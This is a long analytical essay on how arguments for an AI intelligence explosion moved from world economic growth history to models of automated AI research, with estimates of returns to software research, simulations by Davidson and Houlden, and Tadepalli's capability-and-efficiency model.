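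Good was wrong about the date, and he was too confident in writing "unquestionably", because he didn't account for diminishing returns. His machine could take ten years to design a slightly better one, which could then take twenty years to design the next. Machines would keep improving endlessly without an explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky treated the problem as a question about economic returns in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), and Davidson brought in economists' models of growth.

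The defenders of 2025 had returned to an argument that dates from 1965, with better tools to support it. People who worried about AI in the early 2010s also made their case without a projection of world output. MacAskill attended the seminars for Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013, found them frustrating and too speculative to matter, and now says the book's influence proved him wrong. The reliance on growth history around 2020, when a grant-maker wanted to know whether economic history ruled out radical change from AI, may turn out to be the exception.

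### Forethought and the AI companies, 2025 and 2026

Forethought, a research group that Davidson and MacAskill helped to found, published two papers in March 2025. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Davidson left chips out of the feedback loop and asked whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating, which they judged quite possible. Davidson's focus had narrowed from the world economy to AI chips and software together, and then to software alone.

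The other paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, written by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for Forethought, does not depend on that loop. They write that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the computing power available for running AI has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the cost of running AI at a given level of ability has fallen about tenfold a year. Together, these two AI trends would let the number of AI researchers grow about 25-fold a year. Once AI systems do as much research as people, total research effort will grow at roughly that rate, even if AI never speeds up its own improvement. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not.

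The defenders use history as a unit of measurement, asking the reader to imagine everything people invented between 1925 and 2025 arriving in ten years. Their main argument doesn't use any longer trend. In their sequence, growth in physical production comes last, after AI has sped up technological progress and robots have begun to build factories.

By September 2026, people who build AI systems had taken up the argument. Chan and colleagues' paper has 22 authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Eth, Davidson, and Anton Korinek, who had reviewed Davidson's growth report in 2021. Chan and colleagues start from the fact that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that develop them, and ask whether years of AI progress might fit into months. Their paper contains no curve of world growth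 and no projection of world output.

They also make a different kind of claim from Karnofsky's. They write that an intelligence explosion could be the most consequential technological development in history. They do not rank this century against others or say that the explosion's outcome will last, and the decisive-century claim requires both steps.

Anthropic itself made a version of the argument. *When AI builds itself* traces the company's work from 2021, when people wrote code and documents on laptops, to 2025 and 2026, when agents could write whole files. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on a five-page document in which the company warned of a possible intelligence explosion, a term long confined to AI safety circles. Clark told Axios that by the end of 2028, an AI system would more likely than not be able to make a better version of itself when asked, with no further help.

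AI companies can see evidence that a philanthropic foundation could not see in 2021, but they also have products to sell. Karnofsky warned that year against relying on AI developers to forecast transformative AI, comparing this to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. He thought their knowledge was relevant but incomplete, and it is still reasonable to read a forecast like Clark's that way.

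| Text | Role of the growth record | Role of research automation | What accelerates | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes series, 2021 | Shows the century is unusual, answers doubts | Restores the old loop through PASTA | Technology and world output | This century |
| Marginal Revolution email, 2022 | One sign among several | Implicit in "transformative AI" | World output | This century |
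| Davidson, 2023 | Not an input | Speeds up work on chips and algorithms | AI, then world output | About three years |
| Shulman, 2023 | Not the basis of the estimate | AI researchers improve AI | AI, then industry | Years |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Precedent for the economic effects | Main mechanism | Algorithms, then the economy | A decade of progress in a year or less |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Not part of the estimate | Whole mechanism | AI software | Months or years |
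| Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025 | Not part of the main argument | Multiplies research effort | Technology, then industry | A century of progress in a decade |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | None | Main mechanism | AI software | Years of progress in months |

### Why MacAskill changed his mind

MacAskill had argued against the hinge-of-history claim but later changed his mind. When Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked him about this in a 2025 interview, MacAskill answered by contrasting an outside view with an inside view.

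On the outside view, a person could be alive at any time in history, so their own time is very unlikely to be the crucial one. Technological progress had also been stable for a hundred years, and the sensible guess was that it would stay that way. Taking the inside view means looking at how a process works and extrapolating the underlying trends. His example was the start of 2020, when anyone who took the exponential growth of coronavirus cases seriously could see that ordinary life was about to change, whatever the broader trends of the past century suggested.

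He said he had been informally testing the two ways of thinking since 2017, when he first wrote down his argument. People he knew who reasoned from the inside had been right about the pandemic, about when a vaccine would arrive, about solar power and about AI. Some had bet money on their views and earned far higher returns than the market. His other reason was that the evidence about AI had improved. Models were doing fairly well on tests of machine learning research, which he considered the crucial ability, and he said that automating AI research was "in sight".

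His third reason for thinking the next five or ten years are special was that investment is turning AI from a tiny part of the economy into a large one, which can happen only once. He also acknowledged that superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, do not share many of his present views.

His informal test is weaker than he makes it sound. He wished he had done it more formally, and his examples are all fast trends that continued. A complete list might have included others that stopped. The test is also about forecasting. Good predictions about solar panels affect how much he trusts a detailed argument for an unlikely conclusion, but they don't make any given group of people more likely to be the most influential one.

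Unlike Karnofsky, MacAskill had never based a belief in a decisive century on ten thousand years of acceleration. In 2025 he stopped relying on the steady progress of the past century, which had counted against the claim.

### Stated reasons and likely ones

MacAskill also told Wiblin why he now talks about industrial power instead of world output. He said gross domestic product might not measure what matters, because spending could shift to things that machines had not improved, such as live music. Jones had raised the same problem as an objection to growth of 30 percent a year. MacAskill avoids the objection by changing the measure, but he also gives up a forecast that anyone could have checked against national accounts.

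Chan and colleagues' reasons for concentrating on software include the short loop and AI's rapid improvement at AI research. They do not present this as a correction of earlier work.

Criticism of the ancient population figures may also have had some influence, but the dates don't fit this explanation well. Garfinkel published his critique in 2020, before Karnofsky's series, and Karnofsky kept using the growth record in 2021 and 2022 after conceding that it was ambiguous. None of the reasons MacAskill gave concerns the quality of the data.

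Capable coding models are a better explanation for the texts of 2025 and 2026, and MacAskill came close to saying so. But they can't explain how the change began, because Davidson was circulating his takeoff model by early 2023, when AI could help with short pieces of code but could not carry out a research project. The theory narrowed to AI research before the evidence from inside the companies appeared.

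The case probably also changed because its audience did. In 2021 Karnofsky was writing for people who found the idea too wild to consider, so he needed history to persuade them. Chan and colleagues are writing for policymakers who have already watched AI improve, and they spend much of their paper on what governments should do. This is an inference from the texts, since the authors do not discuss it.

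Karnofsky's later work fits the shift from growth history to automated AI research. He joined Anthropic in 2025, and he co-wrote the paper on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks for comparing AI systems with human experts. This work shows which evidence he thought worth collecting, but not whether he still finds the growth record persuasive.

### What the newer argument kept

The strongest evidence that the growth record is still in use comes from Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report that Karnofsky relied on. 80,000 Hours interviewed her in October 2025, seven months after the Forethought papers, and published the interview in February 2026. She tried to explain why informed people disagree so widely about how AI will affect economic growth. Some expect AI to add 0.3 percentage points a year, and others expect growth of 1,000 percent a year or more.

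In her account, each side keeps returning to a simple reading of history. People who expect slow change point out that the leading economies have grown about 2 percent a year for 100 or 150 years, with no visible jump from electricity, television or computers. People who expect fast change look at the last 10,000 years, over which growth rose from perhaps 0.1 percent a year around 3000 BC. They attribute the rise to a feedback loop between population and ideas, which they expect AI and robots to restore. The first group tends to think the ancient figures are too unreliable to use, but both groups accept that growth accelerated in the industrial revolution.

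Cotra counts herself closer to the second group, so her description comes from an insider. But she was describing conversations, and she was answering a question about the economy, for which economic history is the obvious evidence. Someone who asks only whether progress in AI software will accelerate needs that history less. Her account is compatible with the growth record having disappeared from the argument about AI research while remaining in the argument about what happens to the world afterwards, as it did in Aschenbrenner's chapter.

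Roodman reposted his paper unchanged in 2026, but this is weaker evidence and does not amount to a revival of his argument. The foundation that commissioned the work, now called Coefficient Giving, still hosts his 2020 summary with a notice that some of the content may be outdated. The notice is not a retraction, since it also explains the foundation's change of name and does not single out his argument.

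The mathematics survived more completely than the data. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a theoretical paper on the timing of intelligence explosions, places Kremer's model of population and recent models of AI software in the same line of work on quantities that reach infinity at a finite date. The likeness is close enough to calculate. Under full automation, the model that Chan and colleagues use comes down to:

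growth rate of software = c × A^(λ − β)

A is the quality of the software and c is a constant. λ measures how much extra research labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. This is Roodman's equation with software quality in place of world output and λ − β in place of B.

Chan and colleagues use an exponent of 0.39, an average from three areas of AI research, while Roodman's exponent for the world economy was 0.55. Their growth therefore accelerates more gently, with each doubling taking about 76 percent as long as the one before, compared with 68 percent in Roodman's model. It is still much faster because they put the first doubling at about four and a half months, while the world economy's latest doubling took 19 years. If the pattern never broke, software would reach infinity after about 19 months. Like Roodman, Chan and colleagues reject literal infinity,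 because some problems have to be solved in order and chips can run only so fast.

Work on the economic side of the theory also continues. In July 2026, Davidson, Korinek and two other economists, Basil Halperin and Tom Houlden, published *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* It gives conditions under which quantities including economic output would grow to infinity if AI automated research on both software and hardware.

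MacAskill thinks the software loop should get more attention because it would probably come first, but he is more confident about an explosion in industry. He told 80,000 Hours that the software loop might well fizzle out. If factories need no human workers, two should produce twice as much as one, and if they also produce AI that makes the next factories even slightly more efficient, growth will accelerate. Davidson made nearly the same argument in 2021, using a hypothetical example of Google robots. The part of the newer case that MacAskill trusts most is therefore the closest to the old growth models, though it no longer depends on estimates of the world's population in 5000 BC.

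## The software feedback loop and the returns it needs

MacAskill thinks the software loop might fizzle out. That depends on whether the growing number of AI researchers can outpace diminishing returns. Economists summarise this balance in one number, called the returns to software research, or r. If r is above one and AI does all of the research, progress accelerates.

### From better software to more researchers

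Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) also counts prompts and scaffolding as software. Scaffolding is ordinary code that lets a model use tools or work with copies of itself. Some software improvements make AI cheaper at the same level of ability, as in OpenAI's move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Others make it more capable, as in the move to GPT-4. The two kinds overlap, because a company that learns to train a model with half the computing power can use the other half to train a larger model.

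Eth and Davidson think new capabilities have mattered more than savings in computing power, but the savings are easier to measure. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. For language models, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the requirement halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, though the true figure could be anywhere from five to 14 months. The price of running language models fell faster still, partly because of better chips and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a halving time of about six months for both training and running.

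Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so once training ends, the same chips can run many copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to run 20 million AI researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. They divide the about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) that the chips can generate in a day by the about half a million that AI systems produced on research tasks lasting up to eight hours.

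That calculation assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would need no more computing to run than today's systems. Eth and Davidson point out that the first such AI might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of expert thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people, though the number of people they could match would grow as software improved.

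A feedback loop that runs through chip factories is slower than one in software because it requires physical construction. Ord writes that designing a successor to the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips might take decades, while improving a model's initial training takes months. Changes to scaffolding can take seconds, though they affect only a small part of the process.

Eth and Davidson use a toy example to show how progress depends on both the number of researchers and the difficulty of the problems. One AI writes one research paper a month. Its first two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months. The workforce doubles each time but the number of papers needed triples,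 so progress slows.

Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later doubling again takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on, and their total never exceeds eight months, however many there are. Improvements get harder to find in both versions, but progress accelerates in the second because the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two.

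### Jones's equation with AI researchers in it

The equation behind most of this work comes from the economist Charles Jones (not the Benjamin Jones who reviewed Davidson's report). He published it in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity in a whole economy. In Ord's notation it is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. λ and β mean the same as in Chan and colleagues' model. λ is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. The faster ideas become harder to find, the higher β is.

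Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above zero, growth slows as technology advances. Jones suggested that technology still grew exponentially because it allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers.

AI offers another way to supply them. Let C be the computing power available for research, and let A now be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour a company gets from each unit of computing power. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives:

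growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

If the company buys no more chips, C is constant and this becomes the equation that Chan and colleagues use. Growth then speeds up as software improves if r, defined as λ/β, is greater than 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and slows down if r is less than 1. r is also the number of times software doubles when the cumulative amount of research doubles, so it can be estimated from years in which people did the research.

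Ord uses r differently, for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β in the equation for dA/dt. His r must also exceed one for growth to accelerate, but the two numbers otherwise differ. If λ is 1 and β is one third, the ratio λ/β is 3 and Ord's exponent is about 1.67.

The ratio r determines whether growth accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how strongly. If λ is set to 1, β equals 1/r, and each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. This factor is about 0.79 when r is 1.5 and about 1.35 when r is 0.7. The first doubling in the table takes 30 days.

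| Doubling of software | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 40 days | 30 days | 24 days | 19 days |
| Third | 54 days | 30 days | 19 days | 12 days |
| Fourth | 73 days | 30 days | 15 days | 7.5 days |
| Fifth | 98 days | 30 days | 12 days | 4.7 days |
| Time for all five | 296 days | 150 days | 100 days | 73 days |
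| Limit for any number of doublings | none | none | 145 days | 81 days |

Even in the slowest column, software becomes 32 times better in about ten months. Eth and Davidson thought this might be roughly comparable to a year of progress from all sources in 2025, including more and better chips. A loop that fizzles out can therefore still bring a year or so of fast change, at a time when AI systems already match human researchers. But this result depends heavily on the 30-day starting point, which assumes that automation has already made software progress about six times faster than Eth and Davidson's estimate of a doubling every six months.

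The old population loop has the same form, with people on a fixed amount of land in place of AI researchers on a fixed number of chips. Kremer's simplest assumption is that ideas never get harder to find (β = 0) and that twice as many people have twice as many ideas (λ = 1). The exponent λ − β is then 1, the value of B that his theory predicts for population.

The loops differ in ways that favour software. Falling birth rates broke the old loop, but a company that can afford twice as many AI researchers has strong reason to run them. A copy of an AI can also start work immediately, while a child takes about twenty years to become a researcher. However, the loops are alike only in their mathematics. Ideas once came fast enough for population growth to accelerate, but this is not evidence that they will come fast enough for AI progress to accelerate. Defenders of the newer argument therefore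 need estimates of λ and β from software itself.

### Estimates from chess, vision and language models

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), three researchers at Epoch AI, made the original estimates in *Estimating Idea Production*, which compares several ways of calculating r. The simplest is to divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research that went into it. For example, US productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year from 1948 to 2014 while research grew by 5.15 percent a year, which gives an r of 0.27. This method works when both have grown steadily for a long time, but it can be badly wrong otherwise.

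Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers have updated it often since 2013 and have estimated how much playing strength each update added. Erdil and colleagues converted those gains into equivalent savings in computing time, counting about 99 rating points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research by the number of tests the developers ran each day to check proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value is probably below one but could be above it. The shortcut would have given 2.4 from the same data.

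They had no such history for four other fields. They knew roughly how fast efficiency had improved on average over several years, and they counted the people who had published papers on the subject.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Middle estimate of r | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
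| Programs for logic puzzles (SAT solvers) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four middle estimates are above one, but each depends on a single figure for progress. With one data point per field, Erdil and colleagues could not check whether Jones's equation fits. They had to start with an assumed range for r, very wide and centred on exactly one, and then adjust it. They did this using probability formulas that Roodman had worked out in 2020 for world output, so the newer argument uses some of the old one's statistics as well as its equation.

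The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, has the weakest basis. Erdil and colleagues derived its two-year doubling time by combining a remark in another paper's abstract, that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, with the usual rule that hardware performance doubles every two years.

In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the same researchers gave the most weight to the chess estimate because it had the best data. They concluded that r could plausibly be above one, but found no strong evidence for a runaway loop in software alone. They also noted that some of the estimates measure the wrong thing. The equation needs the efficiency of running AI, which determines how many copies fit on a chip. The vision estimate instead measures the efficiency of training, and the one for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) measures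 how much practice a system needs.

Eth and Davidson used the same estimates and came to a more confident conclusion. They put computer vision first because it is closer to the most advanced AI than chess programs are, and they cited preliminary work inside Epoch AI that suggested an r at least as high for language models. Epoch's researchers instead chose the field with the best measurements. Both choices are reasonable, but the result is still uncertain. The estimates support the claim that software research has much higher returns than research in the economy as a whole, where Erdil and colleagues put r at about 0.25, but they don't show whether r for software is above or below one.

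A low r for the whole economy would not rule out an explosion in industry. Erdil and colleagues also consider an economy that reinvests its output in capital and whose research grows along with that capital. Its growth becomes hyperbolic if r + α is above one, where α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 percent. In MacAskill's factories without human workers, α is 1, so any r above zero is enough. With a fixed stock of chips, software needs an r above one because capital isn't growing.

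Ho and Whitfill repeated the exercise for Epoch AI in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), covering computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by counting papers. Chan and colleagues, who rely on this work, report central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. Language models have the highest estimate and the only 90 percent interval entirely above one (1.07 to 3.21). The other two intervals start at 0.73 and 0.38.

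Ho and Whitfill spend much of the article explaining why they distrust their own numbers. Counting only papers about language models leaves out ideas from other fields. Residual connections, which pass information past some of a network's layers, are common in language models, but much of the inspiration for them came from computer vision. Adding all vision papers would not solve the problem, because most have nothing to do with language.

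They therefore tried a different measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold, computing power about 3.7-fold, and the efficiency of language models about threefold. With computing power weighted at two thirds, roughly its share of research spending, r is about 0.96. This measure leaves out researchers elsewhere whose ideas OpenAI used. Their number probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's staff, so including them would raise the estimate.

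The result is also sensitive to the estimate of software progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that range from 1.5-fold a year for initial training at small scale to tenfold for the whole development process. Using tenfold instead of threefold in Ho and Whitfill's calculation would raise r from just below one to about two. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI systems for research, the input that automation would increase most.

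Chan and colleagues add a reason to think the published figures are too high. Computing power grew rapidly in the years the data cover, and some software ideas work well only at large scale, so gains attributed to software may have come partly from chips. Ho and Whitfill's simple correction for the computing power that experiments need would cut every estimate to a third of its value, which puts them all below one. Other errors make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, for example, and these can be large.

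More analysis of the same records is unlikely to settle the matter, so Ho and Whitfill call for experiments. One experiment could assign researchers computing budgets at random to measure how budget size affects what they discover. Others could test how often ideas that work in small training runs also work in large ones, or how much apparent progress in algorithms came from better data. The most informative tests might need as much computing power as training a leading model, which few organisations have. Ho and Whitfill do not expect experiments to resolve the question completely.

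### What a constant r assumes

A forecast based on r depends on its later values as well as its starting value. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the returns stayed at recent levels and nothing else slowed progress, software would be improving ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

They used averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which make r about 1.39. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, although extra researchers normally get in one another's way. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic. They say the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that their ratio, r, is more reliable. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.39, the same tenfold acceleration still happens, but it takes about 23 months instead of 17.

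Keeping r constant also assumes that the next thousandfold improvement will follow the same rule as the last one. Jones designed his equation for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. In an intelligence explosion, the number of researchers might grow by several factors of ten within a few years. The equation doesn't limit how many of them can usefully work at once, so with infinitely many researchers it predicts infinite progress instantly. As Ho and Whitfill point out, even infinitely many copies of a brilliant researcher could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

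Cunningham and colleagues drop the assumption that returns are constant and add up two effects of better software on the pace of further improvement. One is direct, because past discoveries change how hard the next ones are, and the other works through AI systems that do research. In the fully automated version of Jones's equation, the direct effect is 1 − β and the effect through AI is λ, and growth accelerates if their sum exceeds one. This is the same condition as before, but in this form it can hold for a time and then fail.

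They call the result a growth spurt. Suppose AI is very good at improving the low-level code that runs calculations on chips, but no help in designing neural networks. If that code already gets half of the performance the chips allow, it can become at most twice as fast. The loop might accelerate while AI researchers make those gains, then stall. Estimates of r from past data cannot reveal such a limit if researchers have not yet come near it.

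Their condition also applies before AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with an index from Epoch AI, and calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9 percent since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

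Ord questions the form of the equation. Economists usually raise A to a fixed power, which makes every accelerating process head for infinity at a finite date. If the growth rate rose only with the logarithm of A, progress would still accelerate but never reach infinity. Over a limited period, the two can look alike. He also notes that the substitution L = C × A describes growth in the amount of labour, not in intelligence. He calls the result a labour explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making themselves smarter.

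It is unclear whether smarter researchers would raise r. Chan and colleagues say that a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, gains in ability are worth more than the equation allows. Similarly, Ho and Whitfill say that unlimited copies of GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI released in 2019, would arguably change very little. But they add that intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency, in which case measuring progress by intelligence would lower r.

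### How much progress before the loop runs out

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) replaced the constant r with one that falls. They simulated what happens after a company automates all of its AI research. At the start, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and each system is as capable as that researcher and thinks 30 times as fast. The company gets no more chips, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe.

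Three quantities determine the outcome, and Davidson and Houlden gave each a range because they could not measure any of them precisely.

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress, compared with 2020–2024 | 2 to 32 times, middle value 8 | Surveys of AI researchers, lists of possible gains, a simple economic model |
| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6, middle value 1.2 | Epoch AI's estimates, adjusted for limited computing power and for AI becoming smarter |
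| Possible improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 factors of ten | Comparison with how efficiently people learn, plus guesswork about what lies beyond |

For the last quantity, they estimated that AI training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. They then added further possible gains, such as those from better data and learning methods. They describe this as the largest remaining uncertainty.

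If r starts only slightly above one, progress in the simulation accelerates only briefly, because r falls by the same amount each time software doubles, until it reaches zero at the limit. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and the limit is ten orders of magnitude away. After five or six doublings, when software is about 50 times better than at the start, r drops below one and progress begins to slow, although most of the possible improvement is still to come.

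Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges. They expressed the results in years of AI progress at recent rates, counting gains from both software and chips.

| Amount of progress | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60 percent | about 40 percent |
| At least 10 years | about 20 percent | about 10 percent |

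It took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT, and another three to get to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Davidson and Houlden warn against trusting the exact numbers. They are more confident in the broad picture, which is that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as now and might be more than ten times as fast. They don't expect it to be 30 times as fast unless someone discovers a radically different way of building AI.

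These probabilities are less informative about r than they seem. Davidson and Houlden also put the chance that progress accelerates after the initial speed-up at about 60 percent. That figure is their judgement about the evidence in another form, because it follows almost directly from the range they chose for r. Values spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6 are above one about 58 percent of the time.

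The most likely outcome, three years of AI progress in one year, needs little acceleration beyond the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently supplied half of AI progress, so software would have to improve six times as fast as before. A constant sixfold speed-up would be enough, and on their range the chance of an initial speed-up at least that large is again about 60 percent. The return r still matters, because a low value would make the early gains fade before the year was over. But someone who thinks r is slightly below one could accept much of the forecast.

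For AI to make ten years of progress in one year, software would have to improve about 20 times as fast as before, averaged over the whole year, which is well above the middle estimate for the initial speed-up. Software's limits would also have to be more than ten orders of magnitude away, with returns staying favourable until software came close to those limits. Davidson and Houlden think it plausible but unlikely that both conditions hold.

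## Research tasks that AI cannot yet do

Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts when a company has automated all of its AI research, and the condition that r must exceed one rests on the same assumption. No company has reached that point. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which take experienced researchers hours or days. If AI cannot do a necessary task, people must keep doing it at human speed, and the rest of the work may have to wait for them. A task that holds up the rest of the work is called a bottleneck task.

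### More researchers or better ones

Charles Jones's 1995 equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research group, objects to this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If the equation is right, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible. A thousand students could test a thousand settings of a program in an afternoon, but they might never think of building GPT. The same doubt applies to millions of copies of a mediocre AI.

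The usual models describe growth in the amount of AI labour but not in its intelligence, so Ord regards them as something of a lower bound. But they are a lower bound only once AI can do research as well as people can, which is the situation they describe. Before then, extra copies add nothing to a task that none of them can do, so counting AI workers could overstate the speed of progress. Ord says that modelling growth in intelligence itself remains an important gap. One difficulty is that researchers do not agree on what intelligence is or how to measure it.

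Research taste, meaning good judgement about what is worth trying, is the ability people most often expect AI to lack. Cunningham and colleagues use it as their example of how human labour could become a bottleneck. The evidence so far is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed and which next steps were worth taking, so taste is not unique to people. However, judging ideas already proposed is only part of a researcher's job.

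### Why an explosion needs both capability and efficiency

Tadepalli replaces the single quantity of labour with a range of tasks, all necessary for AI development. People can do all of these tasks, and AI can do some. He calls the share of tasks that AI can do its "capability". Its efficiency is how much research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. The numbers of people and chips are fixed, and the company divides both among the tasks to get as much research done as possible.

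With unlimited AI labour, the most research the company could do is:

maximum research output = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between research tasks.

Suppose AI takes over half the tasks. The people who did them move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many people. If tasks cannot substitute for each other at all (σ = 0), research output doubles but cannot rise further, however much AI labour the company has. If they can substitute to some extent, the company can also use more AI work to make up for limited human work, for example by running many more experiments and choosing them less carefully.

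Nobody has measured σ for AI research. Tadepalli uses 0.61, taken from an Epoch AI model of automation across the economy. With that value, the exponent in the formula is about 2.56, so automating half the tasks allows at most about 6 times the research that people could do alone, and automating nine tenths allows about 370 times. The table also shows the results of his equations when AI labour is limited, with the amount of AI labour given relative to the human labour available.

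| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited | Unlimited, with σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 210 | 370 | 10 |
| 99% | 11 | 100 | 960 | 130,000 | 100 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, raising AI labour from 10 times human labour to 1,000 times achieves little, because the company still has to wait for people to do the other half. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and Benjamin Jones's example of cheap corn is another case.

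When AI labour is only ten times human labour, raising the automated share from 90 to 99 percent achieves nothing, because the company must spread the same AI labour over more tasks. When the number of chips is fixed, only better efficiency can increase the AI workforce. Efficiency therefore plays the role in Tadepalli's model that population growth played in the older models.

He turns this into two conditions. Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles, and capability returns are the same measure for the maximum in the formula. Progress keeps accelerating only if both are above one. The efficiency returns are the same r that Eth and Davidson used, applied to the cost of running AI.

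Under Tadepalli's conditions, progress can explode even if AI never does all of the research, as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks fast enough. In his equations, that share approaches zero but never reaches it. At a σ of 0.61, each halving of the human share raises the maximum sixfold. This makes the newer argument easier to defend, because it no longer depends on AI mastering every task.

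### How fast the human share is shrinking

There is no public list of all AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates capability indirectly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate. Since 2023, the time horizon of the best systems has doubled about every 131 days. Chan and colleagues note that, on some tentative extrapolations of recent trends, AI will be automating months-long AI research projects by the middle of 2028.

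To convert the time horizon into a share of tasks, Tadepalli needs to know how research time is divided between long and short tasks. He fits a curve to METR's tasks, and on that curve every doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work left to people. If people did 40 percent of the work, one doubling would leave them about 16 percent and another about 6.5 percent. He attributes 46 percent of the growth in the horizon to software and the rest to more computing power, which his model holds fixed.

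He estimates efficiency growth by combining four estimates of how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls. Together they imply a gain of about 2.5-fold a year, while the research staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The efficiency returns are the ratio of the natural logarithms of these two figures, 0.92 to 0.86. He then runs 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges that reflect the published evidence.

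| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval | Simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both at once | | | 49% |

Progress exploded in 49 percent of the simulations. In 37 percent, AI took over tasks fast enough but efficiency improved too slowly. In 7 percent, efficiency improved fast enough but AI took over tasks too slowly, and in the remaining 7 percent both were too slow. Slow efficiency gains are therefore the more likely constraint. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and the data are too noisy for a precise probability.

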